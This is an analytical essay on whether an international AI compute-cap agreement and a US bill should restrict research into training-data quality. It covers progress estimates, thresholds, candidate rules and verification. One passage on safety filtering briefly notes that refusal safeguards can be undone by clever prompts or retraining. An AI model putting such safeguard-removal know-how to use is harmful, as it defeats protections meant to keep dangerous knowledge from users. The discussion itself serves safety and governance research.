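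If the finding holds, a cap on training runs would slow progress from better methods as well as from more compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, estimates this effect using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, compute needs halve about every 13 months (a 1.9-fold reduction per year) instead of about every 7. Even that slower progress comes mostly from the transformer. The essay concludes that a cap would work better than MIRI assumed and make a research ban less necessary.

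The slowdown could be smaller. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. Under a cap, they would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed budget, and choosing better data is an obvious candidate.

### Catching up is faster than advancing

Progress looks much faster when measured by how soon others can match a capability that some model already has. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) tracked the least training compute that any model had used so far to reach each level on an index of ten benchmarks, then fitted a line to the decline for each level. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

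The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rested on only two or three models. In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah objected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. Overall, Scher expects 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

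Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on text that a better model wrote. This would remain technically possible under a cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that people could keep using models trained before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP. But the catch-up rate can't continue once developers match the best of those models, because they would have no better model to catch up with.

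### How much of the progress is data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explains most recent improvement. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that is larger and closer to the tasks people test. The essay has no detailed measurements, but Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data, and predicted that the data would matter more. Patel and Han later ran a version of that experiment and found separate gains of 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 for recipes, which support the prediction, at least for small models.

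Steven Byrnes gives data a smaller part in the 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The open project nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE tests for $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware and 8 from data. Byrnes more or less admits that these are guesses that multiply to the right total. A factor of 8 over seven years is about 1.35 a year, which is between the 1.51 from data with a 2019 recipe and the roughly 1.26 with a current one.

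Ho's essay for Epoch AI puts total progress, including post-training, at perhaps 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems far too large for changes in architecture to explain. Ho suspects that data accounts for most of the gain and growing compute for much of the rest, but isn't convinced that they add up to the full amount.

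"Data" in these essays includes not only filtering and mixing but also examples that companies pay experts to write, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and distillation. One of Ho's examples is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. No filter of web pages has done anything similar. A reviewer therefore can't take "most progress is data" as evidence about quality classifiers. Patel and Han's result is more relevant, since most of their corpora are selections from Common Crawl.

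| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All pretraining improvements, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Loss of published models on fixed texts |
| Identified changes other than data, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Loss in small experiments, extended to about 10^22 FLOP |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Benchmark scores, including gains after pretraining |
| Recipes and data together, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | Ten easy tests, runs up to 10^19 FLOP |
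| Data alone, with a 2019 recipe | 1.51 | The same runs |
| Data added to a current recipe | About 1.26 | Calculated from the same runs |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Training on a corpus full of clear explanations may barely change loss on an old set of Wikipedia articles but greatly improve scores on a school science test. In an online discussion, a Gundlach coauthor warned that the paper's results concern loss and don't explain broader improvements in capability. Patel and Han's study covers a period that starts after the transformer was introduced, and its training runs are too small to benefit from methods that need scale. The gain also depends on the developer. The transformer helps developers with huge budgets most, careful filtering helps those with small models, and distillation helps latecomers.

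Data's share therefore depends heavily on the total rate of progress. On a logarithmic scale, a data gain between 1.26 and 1.51 is 21 to 38 percent of a threefold rate, but 51 to 91 percent of a rate of 1.57. The lower range is only a rough indication because it comes from dividing a benchmark gain by a rate based on loss. There is little direct evidence on data from the other side. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments. They took a factor of at most 3 for the whole period from the literature, mainly because most older web datasets in the DCLM comparison were within that factor of one another. They consider this highly uncertain and note that newer corpora could have a larger effect.

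### Five years under a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^24 FLOP and never lowers the cap. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a run at the cap after t years performs like a run today with

10^24 × g^t FLOP

If better data alone raises training efficiency at Patel and Han's rate of 1.51 times a year, the gain over five years is 1.51^5, or about 7.9. A run capped at 10^24 FLOP would then match one that uses 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP with today's data, which is between two and three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency triples each year, the five-year gain is 3^5, or 243, and the capped run would match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about half of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.

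For a developer who already has a current recipe, the marginal rate of 1.26 gives a factor of only 3.2 over five years.

| Gain per year | A capped run after five years equals | Years until it matches 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Cap that would cancel five years of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 (data, current recipe) | 3.2 × 10^24 | 27 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 1.51 (data, 2019 recipe) | 7.9 × 10^24 | 15 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
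| 1.57 (recipes and data) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 14 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 3 (all pretraining) | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

The last column matters most for the choice between restricting research and lowering the cap. At a threefold rate, regulators would have to lower the cap below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP within five years. To cancel data gains alone, they could lower it by a fifth to a third each year and still have a cap well above 10^23 FLOP after five years.

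All of this assumes that rates measured at 10^19 FLOP or less hold at 10^24 and stay constant over time. Uncertainty about the overall rate also matters more than everything else. Ho's interval is a factor of 1.5 to 64 per year, so five years of progress could multiply a capped run's effective compute by anywhere from about 8 to about a billion.

### What "significantly" and "dramatically" would mean

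The narrow text of Article VIII restricts methods that "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need. Which improvements this covers depends on the numbers attached to these words. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that frontier companies often find single improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and once in a while about 10x. A threshold of 1.5x would cover the 2x and 10x improvements, a threshold of 3x would cover only the 10x ones, and a threshold of 10x would leave even those on the borderline.

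| Threshold | Compute saved | Years for data work to reach it at 1.51 | At 1.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 67% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.6 | 10 |

Whether a single paper's gain is large enough to restrict depends on the baseline. FineWeb-Edu's gain of 1.5 to 1.6 over FineWeb just reaches the lowest threshold, but FineWeb was built without a quality classifier. BETR, Apple's benchmark-targeted method, gained 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline on the tests it targeted, but only about 1.2 (3.1 divided by 2.6) on other tests. None of these filters reaches 3 against a strong public corpus. Some reach 3 against unfiltered text, but using that baseline would restrict almost every serious filter.

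A gain of 1.5 can also look small when measured by capability. If scores rise by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 1.5 adds 0.9 points, a gain of 3 adds 2.4, and a gain of 10 adds 5. The most natural reading may be that "significantly" begins near a gain of 3 and "dramatically" closer to 10.

A threshold of 10 might miss the transformer, which is the drafters' own example of a sudden jump. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 77 at 2017 budgets but 8 for much smaller runs, so a reviewer who had tested the transformer only at small scale would have let it through.

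When gains are counted across papers, even modest ones eventually reach every threshold. If each paper multiplies the total gain by 1.2, it takes three papers to reach 1.5, seven to reach 3 and thirteen to reach 10. Real gains overlap, so it would usually take more papers. Gundlach and colleagues combined four improvements to the transformer whose separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33.

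Small steps can still add up to a large gain. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the successive speed records for training a small model called NanoGPT, which together made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. These records concern training code more than data, but most of the speedup came from existing ideas, which a rule covering only new inventions would miss.

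The choice of starting point matters even more for accumulated work. The data gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12 with the old recipe, enough to pass all three thresholds, but about 4 with the new recipe, enough to pass only two. If regulators instead compared each new corpus with the previous year's best, the measured gain might never reach 3, even over years of steady improvement.

### The case for restriction

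A compute cap does the least to slow research that works without growing budgets, such as data selection. Ho suggests in the essay for Epoch AI that if training compute is a bottleneck for new algorithms, it may be a weaker one for improvements in data. So although data accounts for a modest part of the threefold trend, it could account for much of the progress that continues once compute stops growing.

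The gain from better data would also compound with other gains. If only training recipes improved, by a factor of 1.24 a year, a run at the unmonitored limit of 10^22 FLOP would match today's run at the cap in about 21 years. If data improved as well, for a joint rate of 1.57 a year, it would take about 10. MIRI's thresholds have little margin for such gains. According to its essay on thresholds, the cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with that much compute and "pre-agreement data quality". The same essay says the agreement would limit improvements in data quality "to some extent".

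Regulators can count chips, but they can't take back a data mixture or classifier once a developer has published it. Anyone with the same data sources can then use it to get the gain, including a group training in secret.

Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, observed that many past improvements to pretraining corpora are the kind that automated researchers could find by testing. Such testing takes less insight than inventing a new architecture, and much of it needs only small training runs.

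Hugging Face gave an AI agent 11,000 hours of H100 time to find a better data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The model, training code and tests stayed fixed. The agent trained 19 models on different mixtures and discovered errors in how the tests graded answers. Its best mixture averaged 62.8 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 58.8 percent for the best mixture that Hugging Face's researchers had found in more than 200,000 hours of H100 time.

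The experiment didn't involve filtering web text. The ten benchmarks used to measure the gain also guided the search, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tests. But the entire compute budget was at most about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That averages roughly 2 × 10^21 for each of the 19 models, well below the level at which MIRI's draft would require monitoring.

### The case against restriction

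Developers can't keep improving a selection from the same web crawl forever, a point Patel and Han make about their own result. Once a filter keeps the best possible selection, further work on filters can't help. Moving from almost no curation to good curation may already have produced most of the available gain. Synthetic text could extend the supply, but the case for restriction would then concern how developers generate text, which an agreement could address separately.

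The measurements also come from models far smaller than those an agreement would cover. Forethought cites Mohri and colleagues' finding on unfiltered text as a sign that some data gains shrink with scale. Their crossing point, near 10^30 FLOP, is too far from 10^24 to establish what happens there, but the trend suggests that 1.26 is more likely too high than too low for a capped run.

Most progress also no longer comes from pretraining data. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, and Forethought calls reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably the greatest single leap of recent years. Ho lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on hard science and mathematics tests, far more than any public data filter has. A ban on filters would not affect this source of progress. This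 is more a reason to restrict reinforcement learning first than to leave filters unrestricted, since an agreement could cover both.

A yearly review could offset data gains by lowering the cap, because those gains have come slowly, in small and often public steps. This would be milder than a ban, which would end open releases and might hamper the work of keeping dangerous material out of training text.

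On current figures, that argument is enough to rule out banning individual filters or mixtures. Their gains over good public alternatives are mostly below a factor of 1.5, and regulators can offset them by adjusting the cap. The accumulated gain, a factor of 3 to 8 over five years, is worth monitoring even if no single paper is worth prohibiting. Automation could strengthen the case for restriction. If AI agents raised the yearly gain from data to a factor of 2, a capped run after five years would match one of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP today, and regulators would have to halve the cap every year to keep up. The limited stock of web text might stop that growth early, but no one has measured how close the best filters are to that limit.

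## How a rule could be drawn and checked

To monitor the accumulated gain from better data, regulators first have to define which work counts. The obvious definition, research on how to choose training text, also covers the work of keeping dangerous material out of models, which depends on the same tools.

### Safety work that a broad rule would cover

Developers remove child sexual abuse material from their training text. Removing duplicates also makes their models reproduce fewer private passages. Most leading laboratories also do some basic safety filtering, as Rathi and Radford note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A safety classifier works much like a quality classifier, but the developer discards the pages most like its training examples instead of keeping them.

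Filtering is attractive because safeguards added after pretraining are easy to undo. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about growing pathogens, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. Users can often extract it with a cleverly worded prompt, and anyone who can download the model can retrain it until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering as a safeguard for downloadable models, using a blocklist to find dangerous documents. Rathi and Radford report that the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model was ten times as robust against retraining by an attacker as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering gave less protection when a user supplied the missing text in the prompt, and the later safeguards worked better in that case.

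Rathi and Radford's study measured how much filtering slows the learning of an unwanted subject. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared two kinds of filtering. Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels medical. Token filtering keeps the page and blocks only the medical words, so an article on genetically modified crops might lose only a passage about vaccines.

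They blocked tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads a medical token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Labeling single tokens requires context from both sides, since "virus" can refer to an infection or malicious software. The classifier therefore combines two small language models, one reading forward and one backward, and applies a linear formula to their combined output. The training labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features with recognizable meanings. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one feature. The classifier had an F1 score of 89 percent on web pages.

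Among the largest models, the one trained with token removal predicted medical articles only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token removal therefore had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1/7,000 on medicine and, judging by exam scores, close to 1 on most other subjects.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the 7,000-fold slowdown is a rough figure. At 20 tokens per parameter, training the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) takes only about 900 times as much compute as training the smallest (61 million). A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to require extrapolating the curve for unfiltered text below its smallest model. The factor of 30 is within the tested range.

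The other tests gave similar results. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside medicine, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering. An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the medical knowledge after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for making a finished model forget a subject. After document filtering, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much as after RMU.

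Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This safety study depended on research into better training data. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb, which would have left little ability to remove. A small model they had pretrained on FineWeb-Edu was also a better medical classifier than a general model six times its size. When they flipped some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but this somewhat reduced performance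 on every subject. A ban on research into better document classifiers would therefore weaken safety filters too.

Filtering is a limited safeguard. The classifier identifies text that contains medical knowledge, which isn't always the text from which a model learns to use that knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses.

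### Five rules and four cases

A regulator could draw the line by technique, by stated purpose, by measured compute-equivalent gain, by the ability the work targets, or by the scale of the experiment. These four invented cases show where the rules differ:

- **An educational-text classifier** has a gain of 1.3 over the best public corpus, measured on tests that played no part in its design.
- **A mixture optimizer** needs a tenth of the usual compute for its search, and the mixtures it finds have a gain of 1.1.
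- **A filter for dangerous biology text** removes pages about making pathogens more harmful. It slows learning of that subject 30-fold and leaves general test scores unchanged.
- **A deduplication tool for Faroese**, a language with about 70,000 speakers, halves the compute needed to reach a given score on Faroese tests. It makes no difference in English.

| What the rule restricts | Educational classifier | Mixture optimizer | Biology filter | Faroese tool |
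|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document classifiers and mixture optimization | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted unless exempt | Free |
| Work meant to raise capability | Restricted | Restricted | Free | Unclear |
| Gains of 1.5 or more | Free | Free | Free | Depends on the test |
| Work on general or dangerous abilities | Restricted | Depends on its goal | Free, but not if reversed | Free |
| Experiments above 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free | Free | Free |

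A rule that lists techniques is fairly easy to apply, because inspectors can usually tell from the code whether a program trains a document classifier. But the educational classifier and the biology filter could use identical code and differ only in their example documents, so if regulators exempt safety filters, they also have to look at purpose.

Developers could also switch to techniques the rule doesn't cover. Matching FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats gave most of the benefit of its filter, so a ban on quality classifiers would achieve little if developers could still choose their mixtures freely. A list of covered techniques can also go out of date quickly. Loss masking, for example, keeps every document in the corpus and every source at its original share, so a rule about filters and mixtures might not cover it.

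A rule based on stated purpose would separate the educational classifier from the biology filter, but it would rely on what developers say. A developer could call the educational classifier a spam filter, which would be partly true because it gives spam low scores. Regulators could check which tests the developer ran, but safety researchers run capability tests too. Rathi and Radford, for example, used MMLU to check that their filter had not damaged the model's performance in other subjects. The result the developer used to choose between versions of the filter would be better evidence of its purpose. The Faroese tool is a hard case even if the developer is honest, because its purpose is to make a model more capable in one language.

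A rule based on measured gain comes closest to addressing the concern behind a compute cap, and it allows the biology filter without a special exemption. However, the gain is unknown until the research is done, so the rule can govern publication or use, but researchers can't use it to decide whether to start. Measuring the gain also takes work, because noise between training runs can hide a small one.

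This threshold would also give developers a reason to understate a filter's gain, whereas those who publish a filter usually want its gain to look large. They could test the filter with a poor cutoff, report a gain of 1.1, and then change only the cutoff before the real training run. Or they could split a twofold improvement into three releases with gains of 1.26 each. Regulators would need to run their own tests at several cutoffs and count related releases together.

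Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that research restrictions should ideally cover only work that raises general capabilities, so that people keep the benefits of less dangerous AI. Drawing the line by ability fits this advice. The rule would leave the Faroese tool and the biology filter unrestricted but would cover the educational classifier, even though it brings only a modest gain, because the rule has no minimum.

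The mixture optimizer doesn't fit well under this rule because it works toward whatever goal the user sets. Optimizing for Faroese text is harmless, but optimizing for a broad set of reasoning tests is general capability research, so regulators would have to restrict particular uses of it. The biology filter has a similar problem because it scores every page by how dangerous it is. A developer who kept the highest-scoring pages would have a training set for the ability the filter was supposed to suppress. An exemption for removing such text should therefore require developers to keep the classifier and the flagged pages secure.

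Regulators could also limit the training data directly. Scher suggests that one way to prevent models that can do AI research might be to limit code to 5 percent of a model's training tokens and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could estimate the share of code by classifying a sample of the corpus. Wang and colleagues tested Ultra-FineWeb in a mixture with 10 percent code, which this limit would prohibit. The limit would not stop developers from selecting better English web pages.

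A limit on the scale of experiments would be the least intrusive of the five rules, and it would restrict none of the four cases. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because a limit low enough to cover RegMix's tiny training runs would also cover student coursework.

A scale limit could still slow data research a little, because small experiments can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu gave better HellaSwag scores than FineWeb after training on 8 billion tokens, but worse scores after 380 billion. A developer who could run only the shorter test would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But even the longer run, with their 1-billion-parameter model, takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, well below 10^22.

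### A rule that applies when the data is used

No single criterion handles all four cases well, but regulators could combine several. Individual filters and mixtures have mostly shown gains below 1.5, so regulators have little reason to stop researchers from developing them. The accumulated gain matters more, and regulators can track it when developers use those filters and mixtures in large training runs.

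Under such a rule, experiments below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval unless they aim at a listed dangerous ability. Before training a larger model, a developer would declare the data sources, classifiers, cutoffs and mixture, and report the measured gain over a fixed public corpus. Regulators would use these reports to decide how far to lower the compute cap.

Anyone could then develop and publish the educational classifier and the mixture optimizer, but a developer who used them in a monitored run would have to declare them. The biology filter would be exempt from any limit on gain, though its developer would have to secure the filter's classifier. The Faroese tool would require no paperwork unless somebody used it in a large model, which would add one line to that model's declaration.

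This rule's weakness is that it lets data gains spread through training runs that nobody monitors. If a public filter lets a model trained with 10^22 FLOP match a model that previously needed 3 × 10^22, regulators may have to lower the monitoring threshold as well as the cap. If data gains sped up to a factor of 2 a year, lowering both to keep up might no longer be practical, and review before publication would become easier to justify.

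In the United States, such a review could be challenged as unconstitutional. In a 1996 case about encryption software, a federal district court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech, but the Supreme Court has never settled the question. A classifier's parameters or a list of mixture percentages might be harder to defend as speech than a program that people can read.

### How little compute data research needs

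Enforcing any rule that covers the research itself would first require finding that research. Wang and colleagues estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens with a model-based classifier takes about 6,000 hours on one H100 chip. At ordinary utilization, that is roughly 10^22 FLOP. Their fastText classifier can score the same text without such chips, in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors. The table compares these figures with the training runs they used to test data. The times for eight chips assume that the work divides evenly.

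| Task | H100-hours | Time on eight H100s | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 15 trillion tokens with fastText | None | None needed | Negligible |
| Score them with a model-based classifier | 6,000 | 31 days | About 10^22, not counted as training |
| Test one set of examples on an existing model | 110 | 14 hours | 6 × 10^19 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens | 1,200 | 6 days | 6 × 10^20 |
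| Train the existing model used for the short tests, once | About 13,000 | 10 weeks | 7 × 10^21 |

The last row is an estimate from their figures for shorter runs. None of the training runs reaches the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft, and one small cluster could do all of this work in a few months.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that much other AI research also needs little compute. Half of the 36 pretraining innovations he listed from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

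The list covers algorithmic innovations, so it applies to data work only by analogy. It also shows a trend in the other direction, with resource requirements doubling each year among innovations that took significant resources. If data research followed the same path, monitoring would become easier, but the short tests in the table suggest the opposite.

Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. A team that uses fastText can filter the corpus without a cluster and needs one only to test whether the filter works well.

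### What inspectors could check

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on AI research, including reviewing training data for prohibited improvements. Developers would log their data, and inspectors would confirm that a model was trained on the logged data, then check whether that data follows the rules. Researchers proposed methods for the confirmation step in 2023, but Scher thinks they need more work before inspectors could rely on them. Inspectors would also have little existing practice to build on. Developers already filter out child sexual abuse material, but outside parties typically don't verify even that.

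Scher warns that the harder problem may be defining and classifying data improvements. A new optimizer appears in the code as new instructions, but a better corpus may consist entirely of old web pages, and how useful each page is depends on what else is in the mixture. Scher suggests asking simpler questions instead: how much of the text is AI-generated, which models developers may use to generate it, and which subjects it covers. Inspectors could, for example, use software that detects AI-written text. Limits based on these questions would help with synthetic data, but they would not identify an improved quality classifier for text that people wrote.

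Inspectors could check a declared filter more directly by repeating it. Suppose a developer says it ran a particular fastText classifier on certain Common Crawl snapshots and kept the top 10 percent. Inspectors could run the same classifier on a random 1 percent of the pages in those snapshots and compare the results with the training corpus. For a pool of 15 trillion tokens, this would take about ten hours on 80 processors. If many pages that should have passed are missing from the corpus, the developer probably used another filter as well.

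A substitute filter would be easy to notice, because filters can select very different pages even when they lead to similar test scores, as DCLM's classifier and one version of Apple's benchmark-targeted method did. The check works best with public web text and is much weaker for licensed or synthetic text, where inspectors may have no original pool to compare with the final selection.

Scher also proposes that AI systems review all code at organizations likely to do restricted research. These systems could report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the review happens every time and that nobody can trick the systems.

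A reviewer often can't learn much about data work from the code alone, because an advance like DCLM's can lie in the choice of example documents. The reviewer would need those documents, the cutoff and the history of rejected versions. These would also show whether the developer chose the filter by its benchmark scores.

Under pre-registration, researchers would submit their plans before starting. Scher sees it mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations and make deliberate ones harder to excuse. He acknowledges that it is hard to predict what research will lead to. This is especially true of data work, where developers may train dozens of models before they know whether a filter helps. Registering a line of research, with its goals and tests, would make more sense than registering every run.

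A team that removes toxic text might discover by accident that its filter also saves compute. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website requires each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and to create or empower an agency that tells researchers what the restrictions are and penalizes violations. International inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and station auditors at organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research, which would include laboratories that do safety filtering.

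Inspectors can also test finished models. A model that is much better than its declared compute and data can explain gives them a reason to investigate. If scores rise by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a filter with a gain of 1.3 would add only about 0.6 points, while an accumulated gain of 8 would add 4.5. Testing is therefore suited to detecting years of undeclared progress, but could easily miss a single filter.

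These checks depend on developers declaring themselves. Someone could improve a filter in secret on a few chips, and monitoring known organizations wouldn't reveal it. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find such projects. Barnett's *The Closing Window* adds that tracking researchers works less well if they can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programs.

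A secret project would still need a large cluster to get the full benefit of its filter. If most large clusters are monitored, inspectors can look for undeclared methods when the project tries to train on one. Scher makes this argument for algorithms, and it is also a good reason to check data at that point. The argument fails if a country has a large hidden data center, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge for verification.

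Legal penalties would also deter people who are unlikely to be inspected. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The drop might be smaller for data work, because many people would still have legitimate reasons to collect, classify and deduplicate text.

### Whether the US bill covers this work

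The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. It would pause advanced AI development, permanently prohibit superintelligence, and create a federal department to oversee advanced AI, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

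The summary by Sanders and Casar doesn't mention training data or research methods. But according to Reason's critical commentary *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill also bans systems that might lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

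A quality classifier does not have that capacity in any ordinary sense, because it sorts web pages and people decide what to do with the result. The same is true of the biology filter and the Faroese tool. A mixture optimizer that fits a formula to small training runs does automate one step of AI development, but it would be an exaggeration to say it automates the whole process. An AI agent that designs mixtures, runs the experiments and corrects the tests, as Hugging Face's agent did, is much closer to what the bill describes. The bill could therefore ban the agent but leave the mixture it found unrestricted.

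Data work could also count as part of developing a banned system. A team that filters text for a frontier model is helping to build that model, and Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research. On that reading, the bill would stop all model development at the leading laboratories, including data work. Criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a data engineer might face them even if nobody intended the model to have a banned characteristic. A university group testing filters on 1-billion-parameter models would probably be unaffected, unless it used a banned system as a research assistant.

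The new department would need data filters for its own work. According to the sponsors' summary, it would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and one of the more robust ways to remove a capability is to filter out the relevant text before training.

Casar has since called for a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term only once, without defining it. A definition that covered any AI system used to improve the next one could include a language model that grades web pages for a filter, as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu. A definition limited to systems that carry out research with little human direction would exclude such a model but still cover agents that search for better data on their own.
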